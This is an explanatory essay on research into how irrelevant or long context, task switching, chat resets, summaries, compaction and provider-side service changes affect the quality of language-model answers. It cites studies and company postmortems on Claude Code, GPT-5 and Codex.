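Irrelevant text can leave a newer model's average score almost unchanged. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, wrote ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each, using meaningless strings such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa". They put these before questions from four tests: MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge), Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard exam) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). GPT-5.5's average scores on the four tests changed by +0.3, +0.6, 0.0 and −0.9 points, respectively.

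However, the model got some questions wrong far more often with the filler and others right far more often. These changes mostly cancelled out in the average. To measure them, the researchers estimated how often a model got each question right with and without filler. For question i, the change is

Δᵢ = success rate with filler, averaged over the ten contexts − success rate without filler

Instability is the average size of the change, whether up or down. For n questions,

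instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) / n

Worst-tail degradation is the average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops, rounding the number of questions up.

Here is a made-up test of five questions:

| Question | Success without filler | Success with filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 30% | −50 |
| C | 40% | 80% | +40 |
| D | 60% | 70% | +10 |
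| E | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The average is 64% both times. Instability is (0 + 50 + 40 + 10 + 0) / 5 = 20 points. Ten percent of five questions rounds up to one question, so worst-tail degradation is the 50-point drop on question B.

Both measures would be above zero even if the filler had no effect. Each success rate came from only 20 answers, and a model that gets a question right half the time might score 12 out of 20 in one batch and 9 in the next. On such a question, chance would produce an average difference of about 13 points. Instability treats every difference as positive, so these errors don't cancel out. Worst-tail degradation uses the questions whose scores fell most, including those that fell by chance.

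Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor from the answers given without filler. They drew random samples from those answers, labelled some "without filler" and the rest "with filler", and calculated both measures. After 1,000 repetitions, they took the average result and subtracted it from the real one. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5's instability was 4.6 points before the correction, of which 2.2 were noise, leaving 2.4. Its worst-tail degradation went from 20.6 to 10.0. As a further check, the researchers used half of the answers to find the worst questions and the other half to measure the drop, which gave 12.0. (Huang and colleagues' filler test for context pollution needed a similar check on chance.)

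The next table shows corrected results on MMLU-Pro for five of the eight models, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

| Model | Score without filler | Change in average | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
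| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Not every average held steady. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA from reading gibberish first.

Individual answers from GPT-5.4 show both kinds of change. When asked which vowel in a list lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, without the filler it chose Z, which isn't a vowel, but with the filler it correctly chose E. When asked who came second in a Champions League group, it correctly answered Liverpool without the filler but wrongly answered Napoli with it.

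People usually move a question to a new chat because the first answer was bad, and some of those questions will go better without the old text. Other questions would have gone worse in a new chat, but people rarely retry a question that has already gone well. A user could therefore become convinced that long chats are harmful even if clearing them made no difference on average.

### Which questions change?

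Different models were affected on different questions. Zhang and colleagues compared the changes on each question between pairs of models and found an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. Noise alone can't explain this, because the changes were fairly consistent within each model. When the researchers split a model's answers into two halves, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. So a colleague's experience with one assistant is a poor guide to which requests another will handle worse in a long context.

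Ambiguous wording didn't predict which questions a model's success rate would change on when filler was added. The model's success rate without the filler was a somewhat better predictor, because the rate tended to change more on questions the model got right only some of the time. But it didn't predict whether the rate would rise or fall.

Length mattered less than one might expect. Even ten tokens of gibberish changed some answers, so part of what looks like a length effect is sensitivity to any change in the input. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, but GPT-5.5's stopped growing after 100. The affected questions also changed as the filler grew. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the effects of 10 and 100 tokens was 0.59, but between 10 and 10,000 tokens only 0.08.

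Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low greatly reduced both measures, but going from medium to high didn't reduce worst-tail degradation any further. At high effort, the calculation errors were mostly gone, but GPT-5.4 still sometimes applied the wrong rule or solved the wrong problem.

### Irrelevant text can cut reasoning short

The protection is weaker if the filler also makes a model reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models olympiad maths and graduate-level science problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, or after the model had dealt with an unrelated problem in the same chat. In nearly every combination, the models reasoned less than when they saw the problem alone. On the maths problems, Qwen3.5-27B wrote an average of 28,771 reasoning tokens without Shakespeare and 16,415 with it, and its accuracy fell from 74.5%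 to 67.8%.

Less reasoning does not always reduce accuracy. The largest cut in reasoning was 74%, by Gemini 3 Flash on the science problems, and its accuracy there fell by less than a point. When the researchers repeated 30 of the maths problems 50 times each with two other models, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones. A user could therefore work in a cluttered session without noticing a problem until they made a difficult request.

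The models mostly saved tokens by checking their work less. In an analysis of Qwen3-32B, the part of the reasoning before the first possible answer was 12% shorter with Shakespeare as filler, while the part after it was 36% shorter. To test whether the filler caused this directly, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was almost complete, deleted the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. The model stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no filler and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it, even though the reasoning up to that point was identical.

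Telling the models to think as hard as possible didn't restore the lost reasoning. Making them check again helped somewhat, and it helped more when the filler was removed. After rechecking, Gemma 4 31B solved 68.3% of the maths problems with the Shakespeare filler still in the context and 71.8% with it removed, close to the 72.7% it scored when it never saw the filler.

Lee and colleagues found the opposite effect with passages that resembled the problem. The closer the resemblance, the more their models reasoned and the less accurate they became. The two findings are compatible, because a model can dismiss Shakespeare in a sentence and then, for whatever reason, stop early, but it may spend a long time working out whether a similar passage matters.

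### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the task. In Chroma's study, the answer was somewhere in the long text. In Zhang and colleagues' *The Illusion of Robustness*, the question came after the long text and could be answered without it. Both studies tested GPT-4.1. Its accuracy fell as Chroma's texts grew, but 10,000 tokens of gibberish moved its average by less than a point on each of Zhang and colleagues' four tests. For this model at least, the long text did more harm when the model had to use it.

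Newer models still have that problem. *LEAPS* (2026), a test from October, gave 30 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, up to 512,000 tokens. Performance still declined with length when a model had to track something that changed through the text or learn a pattern from it. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well with 128,000 tokens on an easier version of the task, but every model's score collapsed when the task was harder. Long contexts seem to do more harm on harder tasks, much as rare programming languages do.

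The age and size of the model matter too. In Du and colleagues' study, the largest losses were in models with seven or eight billion weights, and the bigger models lost much less. Later models seem less prone to cutting their reasoning short. In Zhang and colleagues' tests at high effort, filler shortened the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, by a fifth, but shortened GPT-5.5's by only 1%.

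The effect of the type of filler is harder to separate from the other differences between the studies. On GPQA, gpt-oss-120b lost 2 points after gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' study and 21 points after Shakespeare in Rodionov and colleagues'. Gibberish may be easier to ignore than English, but Zhang and colleagues also ran the model at low reasoning effort. At that setting it scored 63% without filler instead of 78%, so it had less careful reasoning to lose.

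A long context is a plausible cause of a poor answer when the answer depends on details scattered through a long session or a large set of files. It is a less plausible one when a recent model fails at a short request that needs nothing from the earlier text.

### Unrelated tasks in the same chat

Many people keep one chat open all day and use it for unrelated tasks. *LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) tested how switching tasks affects older models. Each conversation contained six exchanges on one task, all with correct answers, followed by a question on another. GPT-4's accuracy at abstract algebra was 9% lower after it classified six film reviews as positive or negative than in an empty chat, while Mistral-7B's was 12% higher. When classifying film reviews was the final task, most changes in accuracy were within 3%.

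The researchers also wanted a measure that would work without knowing the right answer. If r is the answer a model gives in an empty chat, they calculated

τ = average of log [ P(r | question) / P(r | earlier chat, question) ]

A τ of zero means that the earlier chat leaves the original answer as likely as before, and a τ of 0.69 means that it halves the probability. When Llama 2 7B went from film reviews to algebra, τ reached 9.91, so its original answers had become thousands of times less likely. A high τ doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, because the original answer may have been wrong. Gupta and colleagues couldn't calculate τ for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 because they had no access to those models' probabilities.

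*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on graduate-level science questions placed after up to 64,000 tokens of other people's chats. With the longer chats, the models lost between 3.5% and 13% of their accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 52% to 45% after 4,000 tokens and then stayed about level. GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation also stopped growing early.

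A second experiment produced much larger drops. The earlier conversation was a quiz on subjects such as history and law, and the instructions for answering appeared only at the very top. Gemini Flash fell from 47.6% to 12.8%. Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored 25%. A score that far below chance suggests a cause other than mistakes in science. Hankache and colleagues found that the models often gave their answers in a format that the marking program couldn't read. When the researchers repeated the instructions just before the question, Gemini Flash recovered to 43.8%. A person would have understood many of the rejected answers, but software that depends on a fixed format would fail on them too.

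The size of the harm also depends on what the chat is compared with. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) compares chats that switch tasks with chats that stay on the same task, not with empty ones. Earlier questions of the same kind can serve as worked examples, so a model may do worse after a switch because it has lost that help. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, six earlier algebra questions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at algebra by 16% compared with an empty chat, while six film reviews barely changed it.

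## When does a fresh session help, and when does it hurt?

A new chat removes old errors and excess text, but it also removes the decisions the user and the model reached, the drafts the model wrote and the results of any tools it ran. Whether this helps or hurts depends on what the next request needs.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), a paper from the University of California, San Diego, and Microsoft Research, sorts users' messages by whether the model needs the assistant's earlier replies to answer them. The model can answer a self-contained message, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, from the user's messages alone. A referential message, such as "sharpen sentence 2", depends on something only the assistant wrote. Agents need the assistant's side of the conversation even more, because it also includes the results of their tool calls.

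A coding agent's standing instructions carry over into a new chat. *SWE-Residual* (2026) describes how unfinished code, tests, notes and build outputs from an earlier run can also remain in the project's files.

Wiping the files too can destroy progress. In a repair task from *Returning to Development States* (2026), that progress was stored in a database outside the project folder. Agents that started from scratch failed all five times, and so did agents that got only the earlier code changes. Agents that got a copy of the whole machine succeeded four times out of five. The task was designed so that the database would matter, so these results don't show how often a restart loses progress.

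### Rebuilding a conversation from the user's messages

*Agentic Context Management* tests a compromise between keeping everything and deleting the assistant's side. Before the assistant answers, a second model, called the analyser, reads the system prompt and the user's messages, without the replies. It writes out everything the user currently wants, keeping only the latest version of any detail that changed. The analyser then gets this specification along with the whole conversation and audits the assistant's work, listing what fits the specification and what conflicts with it. The harness can use the analysis in three ways:

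- Augment adds it to the end of the conversation and deletes nothing.
- Reset replaces the conversation with the specification, a restatement of the work that passed the audit and the user's latest message.
- Rewrite has a model compose a new context from the analysis and the old conversation.

Reset and Rewrite act only if the audit finds a problem. A more cautious version, Gated Reset, also skips the first message or two and allows at most three resets per conversation. The process adds two or three model calls each time.

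Gated Reset worked best on the requests that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces, because the user's messages contain the whole task. GPT-5-mini solved 15.8% of a set of programming problems with the full history and 64.4% with Gated Reset. It solved even more, 73.7%, with assistant omission, since solving the task doesn't require the assistant's replies.

The researchers also tried tests in which the user's messages depend more on the assistant's work. The table shows GPT-5.4's scores.

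| Test | Full history | Assistant omission | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests split into pieces | 60.4 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Maths and programming with a simulated collaborator | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| Telecom support using tools | 68.4 | 0.0 | 57.9 |

The differences in the second row come to at most three problems out of 40. In the third row, where the researchers used Gated Reset, the agent scored zero with assistant omission. It had no record of the checks it had already run, so it kept repeating them until it reached its step limit. Two other models also scored zero. Gated Reset avoided this failure, but all three models still scored 7 to 12 points higher with the full history. With 19 tasks run three times each, gaps of that size could be due to chance.

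There may also have been little context pollution to remove. One of the researchers read 11 tasks that GPT-5-mini had failed with its full history and judged that only one failure looked like context pollution. In most of the others, the agent ran out of steps or never tried the right fix, and clearing the history would not have helped with either problem.

Ordinary chats have no answer key, so GPT-5-mini judged pairs of replies instead. It preferred the reply written after Gated Reset to the one written from the full history 83.8% of the time. But this preference depends on the judge. In a separate check on 51 replies by DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini preferred Reset to assistant omission, while GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.7 preferred omission.

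The jump from 15.8% to 64.4% also exaggerates what a user could expect, because the researchers picked problems that GPT-5-mini had usually failed with its full history, then replayed saved conversations and regenerated only the last answer. The gains on the complete sets of problems were smaller but still substantial. With GPT-5.4 mini, Reset raised the score on all 100 programming problems from 83% to 92%. On all 107 database requests, the score rose from 56.1% to 75.7%. The maths results are less convincing, because in nearly half of the cases the researchers checked, the analyser had already worked out the answer and included it in its notes.

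To see where the harm came from, the researchers took 111 passages from the assistant's side of 30 conversations and regenerated the final answer with and without each one. Most passages made little difference. Sixteen changed the success rate by at least 25 points, compared with about nine expected by chance. The harm therefore seems to come from a few passages, but Reset doesn't selectively remove them. It discarded 61 of the 66 passages that the researchers could trace, including useful ones. Reset helps by restating the request well, which is why it doesn't help when the user's messages don't contain the task.

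### Why a failing chat should not write its own summary

People often move to a new chat by asking the model to summarize the old one. The summary will probably be accurate, so it can carry the old chat's mistakes into the new one.

In one experiment, the analyser could see the assistant's replies when it wrote the specification. GPT-5-mini's scores with Augment fell from 80% to 40% in maths, from 53% to 11% in programming and from 32% to 8% in database queries. Without any analysis, it had scored 60%, 16% and 4%. Each figure comes from a single run on 19 to 25 problems, so the difference between 11% and 16% is one problem. The drops that followed from showing the analyser the replies are too large to dismiss. A reviewer that reads faulty reasoning tends to adopt it, which the researchers call contagion.

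Warning the analyser about this wasn't enough. In a smaller test, the researchers told it to trace every requirement to something the user had said and to treat the assistant's interpretations as guesses. GPT-5-mini then scored 40% in maths, compared with 80% when the analyser couldn't see the assistant's replies.

In another test, closer to an ordinary summary, a model condensed the conversation before each answer, with instructions to preserve its content faithfully. It didn't point out an assistant error in any of 340 summaries. On the 107 database requests, scores with the summaries were 47.7% to 53.3%, slightly worse than the 56.1% with the full history. Using more computation for the summaries didn't help.

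Separate models wrote the summaries in these experiments, but a chat that summarises itself reads the same faulty replies, so it should be at least as vulnerable. Huang and colleagues' one-sentence summaries did much better, perhaps because they left the user's messages intact and were too short to carry much faulty reasoning.

A user can imitate the analyser's first step by copying only their own messages into a new chat and asking the model to combine them into one complete request. They should then check that request, because scattered messages don't work as well as a well-written request. GPT-5.4 mini answered 63.6% of the database requests correctly when it got the pieces joined into one message and 94.4% when it got the original request. The simulated user sometimes changed the meaning of a piece when rewording it, and real users can make the same mistake.

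### When the harness writes the summary

Compaction automatically replaces a long history with something shorter, usually a summary. Users don't choose it and may not notice it. *TraceLab* (2026) found it in 9.7% of coding sessions (4.5% for Claude and 18.4% for OpenAI's Codex). Of the coding agents that *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared, only Google's Gemini CLI checks the summary.

A summary can preserve wrong decisions and lose correct ones. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a session in which a user complained about stray line breaks in text copied from a coding tool called Pi. The agent, which ran on the model Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that an extension could intercept Pi's copy function and clean up the text. Compaction happened before it had written any code for the extension. The agent then built a clumsier workaround and wrongly told the user that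 nobody could intercept the copy function.

Woolford and Suzuki reran the session many times from the moment before compaction. With its history intact, the agent carried out its original plan in all 15 runs. With Pi's standard summary, it did so in 13 of 35. A third method, which Woolford designed, keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible prose word for word, removes the bulky tool results, and lets the agent look up what is missing. With that method, the agent did so in 24 of 35 runs.

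Of the 35 standard summaries, 26 stated flatly that the interception was impossible. Before compaction, the agent had considered whether it was impossible and decided it wasn't, but the summaries included only the doubt. Some agents then treated the summary's conclusion as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no way in. The summary's wording can't be the whole explanation, because several agents overcame a very negative summary. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, though, the plan survived in none of 20 runs with a summary and in 14 of 20 with the word-for-word record, even without access to the agent's earlier reasoning.

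These rates come from a single session, which the researchers chose because compaction had derailed it, so they don't apply to compaction in general. But the session is a clear example of a long history that was worth keeping. A user who restarts after the agent has solved the hard part of a problem, but before any of the solution is in a file, takes the same risk.

### Restating, branching and repairing

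The mildest alternative is to restate the whole request in the old chat. In earlier experiments, this recovered roughly half of the lost performance, and the old messages seemed to cause some of the remaining loss. *Agentic Context Management* allows a more direct comparison, because Augment and Reset use the same analysis but only Augment keeps the old conversation. For GPT-5-mini, removing the old conversation raised scores in programming and database queries by 5 to 16 points. For GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6, it added less than two points on average. With newer models, a careful restatement that also points out the errors may help nearly as much as a new chat.

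Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automated the decision to restart by measuring how uncertain the model is about each token it writes. If p(v) is the probability it gives to token v, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is 0 when the model gives one token all the probability, and 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two tokens. If a reply's average entropy exceeds the previous reply's by more than a set amount, the software has the model rewrite all the user's messages as one request, which a new instance then answers.

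On Laban and colleagues' split requests, this raised scores by an average of 56.6% of their original value. GPT-4.1's score rose from 46% to 96% on database queries and from 72.6% to 81.7% on programming. Khalid and colleagues took the original scores from the earlier study instead of rerunning those conversations, so other differences between the studies may account for some of the gain.

Another test, on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, compared ways of timing the restart. On one task, writing commands for other software, restarts triggered by uncertainty raised accuracy by 12.5 points. Restarts at fixed intervals raised it by 8.5 points and random restarts by 4.5, although both methods restarted more often. Chat users can't see the probabilities used to measure uncertainty, so they need a cruder signal.

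The number of failed attempts is one candidate. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, had 18 models repeatedly try to fix their own solutions to short Python problems. Most lost 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. The researchers modelled the decline as

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

where E is how effective attempt t is, E₀ is the starting value and λ is the rate of decline. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, so its effectiveness halved about every 1.5 attempts. This doesn't prove that the failed fixes did the damage, because the bugs left after each attempt are also the harder ones. Anthropic's advice to clear the conversation after two failed corrections is roughly in line with these figures, but it is a rule of thumb.

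Branching means going back to an earlier point in a conversation and continuing from there, keeping everything up to that point. Some chat apps let users branch by editing an old message. In *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025) wrote 30 programming conversations with three irrelevant digressions each, then asked GPT-4 a final question with or without the digressions in its context. Removing them cut the context from 31 messages to 13. Another instance of GPT-4 rated the answers without digressions 8.67 out of 10 on average and the answers with them 8.46, but it rated their accuracy almost the same. The digressions contained no deliberate mistakes, so the study doesn't measure the benefit of going back to just before an error, which could be larger.

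The most selective option is to find and repair only the faulty step. In October's *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, an assistant plays Twenty Questions and sometimes misinterprets an answer, which rules out the right solution. After a wrong guess, software estimates the probability of every other solution. It then scores each earlier step by adding up the probabilities of the solutions that step ruled out. In a made-up example, the software estimates a 60% probability that the animal is a penguin, 30% that it is an ostrich and 10% that it is a bat. The step that recorded "it can fly" ruled out the penguin and the ostrich, so its score is 90%. The software drops steps with high scores, asks the user to confirm those with middling scores and leaves the rest alone.

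In conversations where the mistakes arose naturally, this method needed 8.1 further interactions on average to reach the right answer, while a full restart needed 41.8. When the task was to collect a user's requirements for something like a hotel booking, the gap was only 2.6 to 3.2, and restarting beat the simpler repair methods. Restarting takes little effort when the user can supply everything again in a few messages, but much more when that information took many questions to establish.

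The software needs a complete list of possible solutions, which a programmer with a stubborn bug doesn't have. The programmer could instead go through the assistant's assumptions and check the doubtful ones. Asking the model to find its own mistake is less promising. When Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own earlier steps by how likely they were to be wrong, recovery took considerably longer than when the software ranked them.

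### What to carry into the new session

*Agentic Context Management* includes a real debugging conversation that shows what to keep. A user was trying to build a Java project with Maven in GitHub Codespaces, an online programming environment, and Maven reported that it had no compiler. The assistant saw the words "Runtime Environment" in the output of "java -version" and concluded that the Java development kit (JDK) was missing. That inference was unreliable, because the same words often appear when the JDK is installed. The user followed the assistant's advice and then got another error, "invalid target release: 17", which persisted.

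Without the assistant's earlier replies, GPT-5-mini suggested installation steps that the user had already tried. With the full history, it still repeated some of them. After Gated Reset, it explained that Maven might be using a different copy of Java from the one that "java -version" reports, and it suggested new fixes. The researchers chose this conversation because their method worked well in it.

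The user could have written a similar summary by hand. The following note is an illustration, with some details filled in:

> I'm trying to build a Java project that targets Java 17 with "mvn clean install" in GitHub Codespaces. The build first failed with "No compiler is provided". I installed a JDK with apt-get, and now the build fails with "Fatal error compiling: error: invalid target release: 17". Running the installation again changed nothing. I haven't checked whether javac is available, what JAVA_HOME is set to or which Java Maven is using. My pom.xml file and the full error output are below.

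No study has tested this exact format, but its contents follow from the results above. It gives the whole request at once and copies the error exactly. It includes the failed attempts, which assistant omission would have lost, and leaves out the assistant's theory about "Runtime Environment". It also reports what happened ("I installed a JDK and got a different error") without concluding that "the JDK isn't the problem". A similar conclusion misled the agents working on Pi, and this one could have been wrong because Maven may not have been using the new JDK.

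Longer projects need a fuller record. *StateHarness* (2026) has the agent keep a log of changes, test results, decisions and rejected assumptions, along with the reasons for them, because the next session may well raise the same doubts. In the Pi session, it would have helped to record how an extension can reach the copy function. A user who moves a coding agent to a new session should also say whether to keep or discard the unfinished changes in the project's files. If the next request is to shorten a function that the old assistant wrote, the note has to include that function.

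## When was the service itself changed?

Even with a perfect handover note, a user can get worse answers the next day because the provider has changed the service. The provider sets the reasoning effort, writes the system prompt, maintains the harness and decides which server handles each request. It can alter any of these without changing the model's displayed name. Users often suspect such changes but can rarely prove them, though in several cases the companies later confirmed that something had gone wrong.

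### Three changes to Claude Code

In the best-documented case, from spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the software around the model. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

| Change | In force | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort of medium instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
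| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much faster answers on most tasks. A pop-up told users about the change, but most stayed on the new default. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that people on the Pro versions of the desktop app and of Cowork, a related product, couldn't change the setting. Anthropic now says the change was the wrong tradeoff.

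Anthropic told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. It added these word limits because Opus 4.7 is wordier than its predecessor, although the company also says the extra words make it smarter on hard problems. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic chose to report only this test, so the 3% isn't an estimate of the average harm, and a drop that small takes a great many runs to detect.

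The dates help explain why users contradicted each other. Someone who set the effort by hand and never left a session idle would have had no trouble until 16 April. A colleague with the same subscription who kept the default effort and left sessions idle during long breaks could have had five bad weeks. Nolan's article about the backlash appeared on 14 April, after Anthropic had reversed the first two changes but before it made the third.

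### The bug that looked like a polluted session

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that Claude can see why it made an earlier edit. It also relies on the discount for unchanged text. After a period of inactivity, Anthropic's servers discard their saved calculations and have to process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes an extreme case from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. If a user returned to a 900,000-token session after an hour, a single message would use a significant part of their allowance.

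Anthropic's solution was to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. Claude still had a record of what it had done, but it lost more and more of its reasons for doing it. A message sent while Claude was using a tool also counted as a new turn, so Claude could lose its reasoning about the task it was working on.

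The bug left too little in the context, but to a user it would have looked the same as context pollution. The session started well, but after a lot of work Claude began to repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, so starting a new one would have solved the problem, and the user would naturally have blamed clutter in the old one. Trimming the history further, a sensible response to pollution, would have made the problem worse.

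Losing old reasoning isn't always harmful. The reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test did very well without it because each sum was easy to work out again. But the agent working on Pi lost a conclusion that was hard to reach a second time, and long coding sessions contain many decisions like that.

Some users complained that their allowances were running out too fast, which was a clue against pollution. Deleting the reasoning changed the start of the conversation, so the servers couldn't reuse their calculations and each turn took more computation. Anthropic believes this explains the complaints. Old errors in an otherwise unchanged history wouldn't have had that effect.

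The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to spot. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tried the version that customers had. Finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code, along with the related code they needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

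### A customer's own records

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to Rentier Digital's summary, the median length of Claude's reasoning fell from 2,200 characters in January to 600 in March, and the number of files it read before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0.

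Cherny replied that the analysis was probably wrong about some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing the full reasoning to users. That is a fair objection to the first figure but not to the second, which counts actions that the log records whether or not the reasoning is visible.

The symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the causes Anthropic found, as InfoQ says, but the dates fit less well. According to Nolan, the shift began in late February, before any of the three changes. Anthropic had introduced "adaptive thinking" in early February, which lets Opus 4.6 decide how much to reason about each task, and that could have contributed. Laurenzo's projects may also have changed over those months. The records are good evidence that Claude behaved differently in her sessions, but not of why it did.

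### Three bugs at once in 2025

Anthropic had published a similar account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the previous September. It describes faults in the servers themselves, which affected the API as well as the company's apps.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August 2025, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version with a one-million-token context window. Only 0.8% of requests were affected until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers caused many more to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were affected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted while the fault lasted. The error was much less common for customers who reached Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and affecting less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex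 AI.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Suppose every session has 50 requests and 16% of all requests go wrong. If each request went to a random server, nearly every session would contain some bad answers, about eight on average. With perfectly sticky routing, the average would be the same, but 16% of sessions would have only bad answers and the rest would have none. Starting a new chat might also move the user to a new server, so a restart could help even if the old conversation wasn't causing the problem.

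The second fault, a misconfiguration on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and code sometimes contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault could instead remove the best token. Before drawing a token at random, the software narrows the choice to the likeliest ones. Anthropic's models run across many chips, and to save time the software used an approximate method to find those tokens. For certain combinations of model and workload, the method returned completely wrong results. After "the cat sat on the", for example, "mat" might not be a candidate. A workaround from December 2024 had masked the problem until 26 August, when engineers removed it because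 they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug came and went depending on unrelated factors, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, thinks it may have affected Opus 3 and could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4. Anthropic does not say what share of requests this fault or the misconfiguration affected.

Anthropic's benchmarks missed all of this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Early complaints resembled the ones users routinely make. Willison (2025) reposted the company's first admission on 30 August, which covered 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1, and called it notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

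### GPT-5 and its router

Windows Central's *Sam Altman Touted GPT-5 as Revolutionary* describes how ChatGPT presented GPT-5 as one model when it launched in August 2025. The name covered a fast model and a slower one that reasoned first, and a router chose between them for each message, so "the same model" could mean either one. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the router had been broken for part of the previous day, which had made GPT-5 seem much dumber.

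Even when a router works as intended, the model that answers a request depends on how the user words it, so a rephrased question may do better because it reached a different model. Many early judgments of GPT-5 differed because people had been using different models under that one name. Paying users could avoid the problem by selecting the reasoning model themselves.

Coding agents can also mix models within a job. According to InfoQ, Reddit users have complained that Claude Code gives parts of a job to Haiku, Anthropic's cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that only its detailed logs show this.

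### Codex and Astra

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew after the company released GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. Codex's lead, Thibault Sottiaux (Tibo), put a team on the problem full-time for a week. The team removed more than 60 internal switches that controlled features, moved OpenAI's staff onto the same setup as customers, and traced individual bad sessions to the hardware that had run them. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that they found a collection of smaller faults rather than a single large one.

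The team stopped using some older hardware because it performed slightly worse. A bug in the software that forces answers into a required format had pushed the model into sequences of tokens unlike those it was trained on, and the model sometimes switched language mid-sentence. In one example, an explanation of some code changes from English to Korean. The team estimated that this affected under 0.25% of sessions. An update had also added two extra line breaks to the text describing the model's tools, but the team concluded that these did not affect performance. That is plausible for average performance, though Zhang and colleagues' experiments with short strings of gibberish suggest that some individual answers may have changed.

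Other causes lay in how people were using Codex. More sessions were running long enough to trigger compaction, and users were connecting more outside tools. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, so a programmer who blamed OpenAI for worse results in October may have been seeing the effect of a session that relied on summaries of earlier summaries. OpenAI improved the summaries and added a warning about long conversations. It didn't publish its test results, so outsiders can't tell how large any of these effects were.

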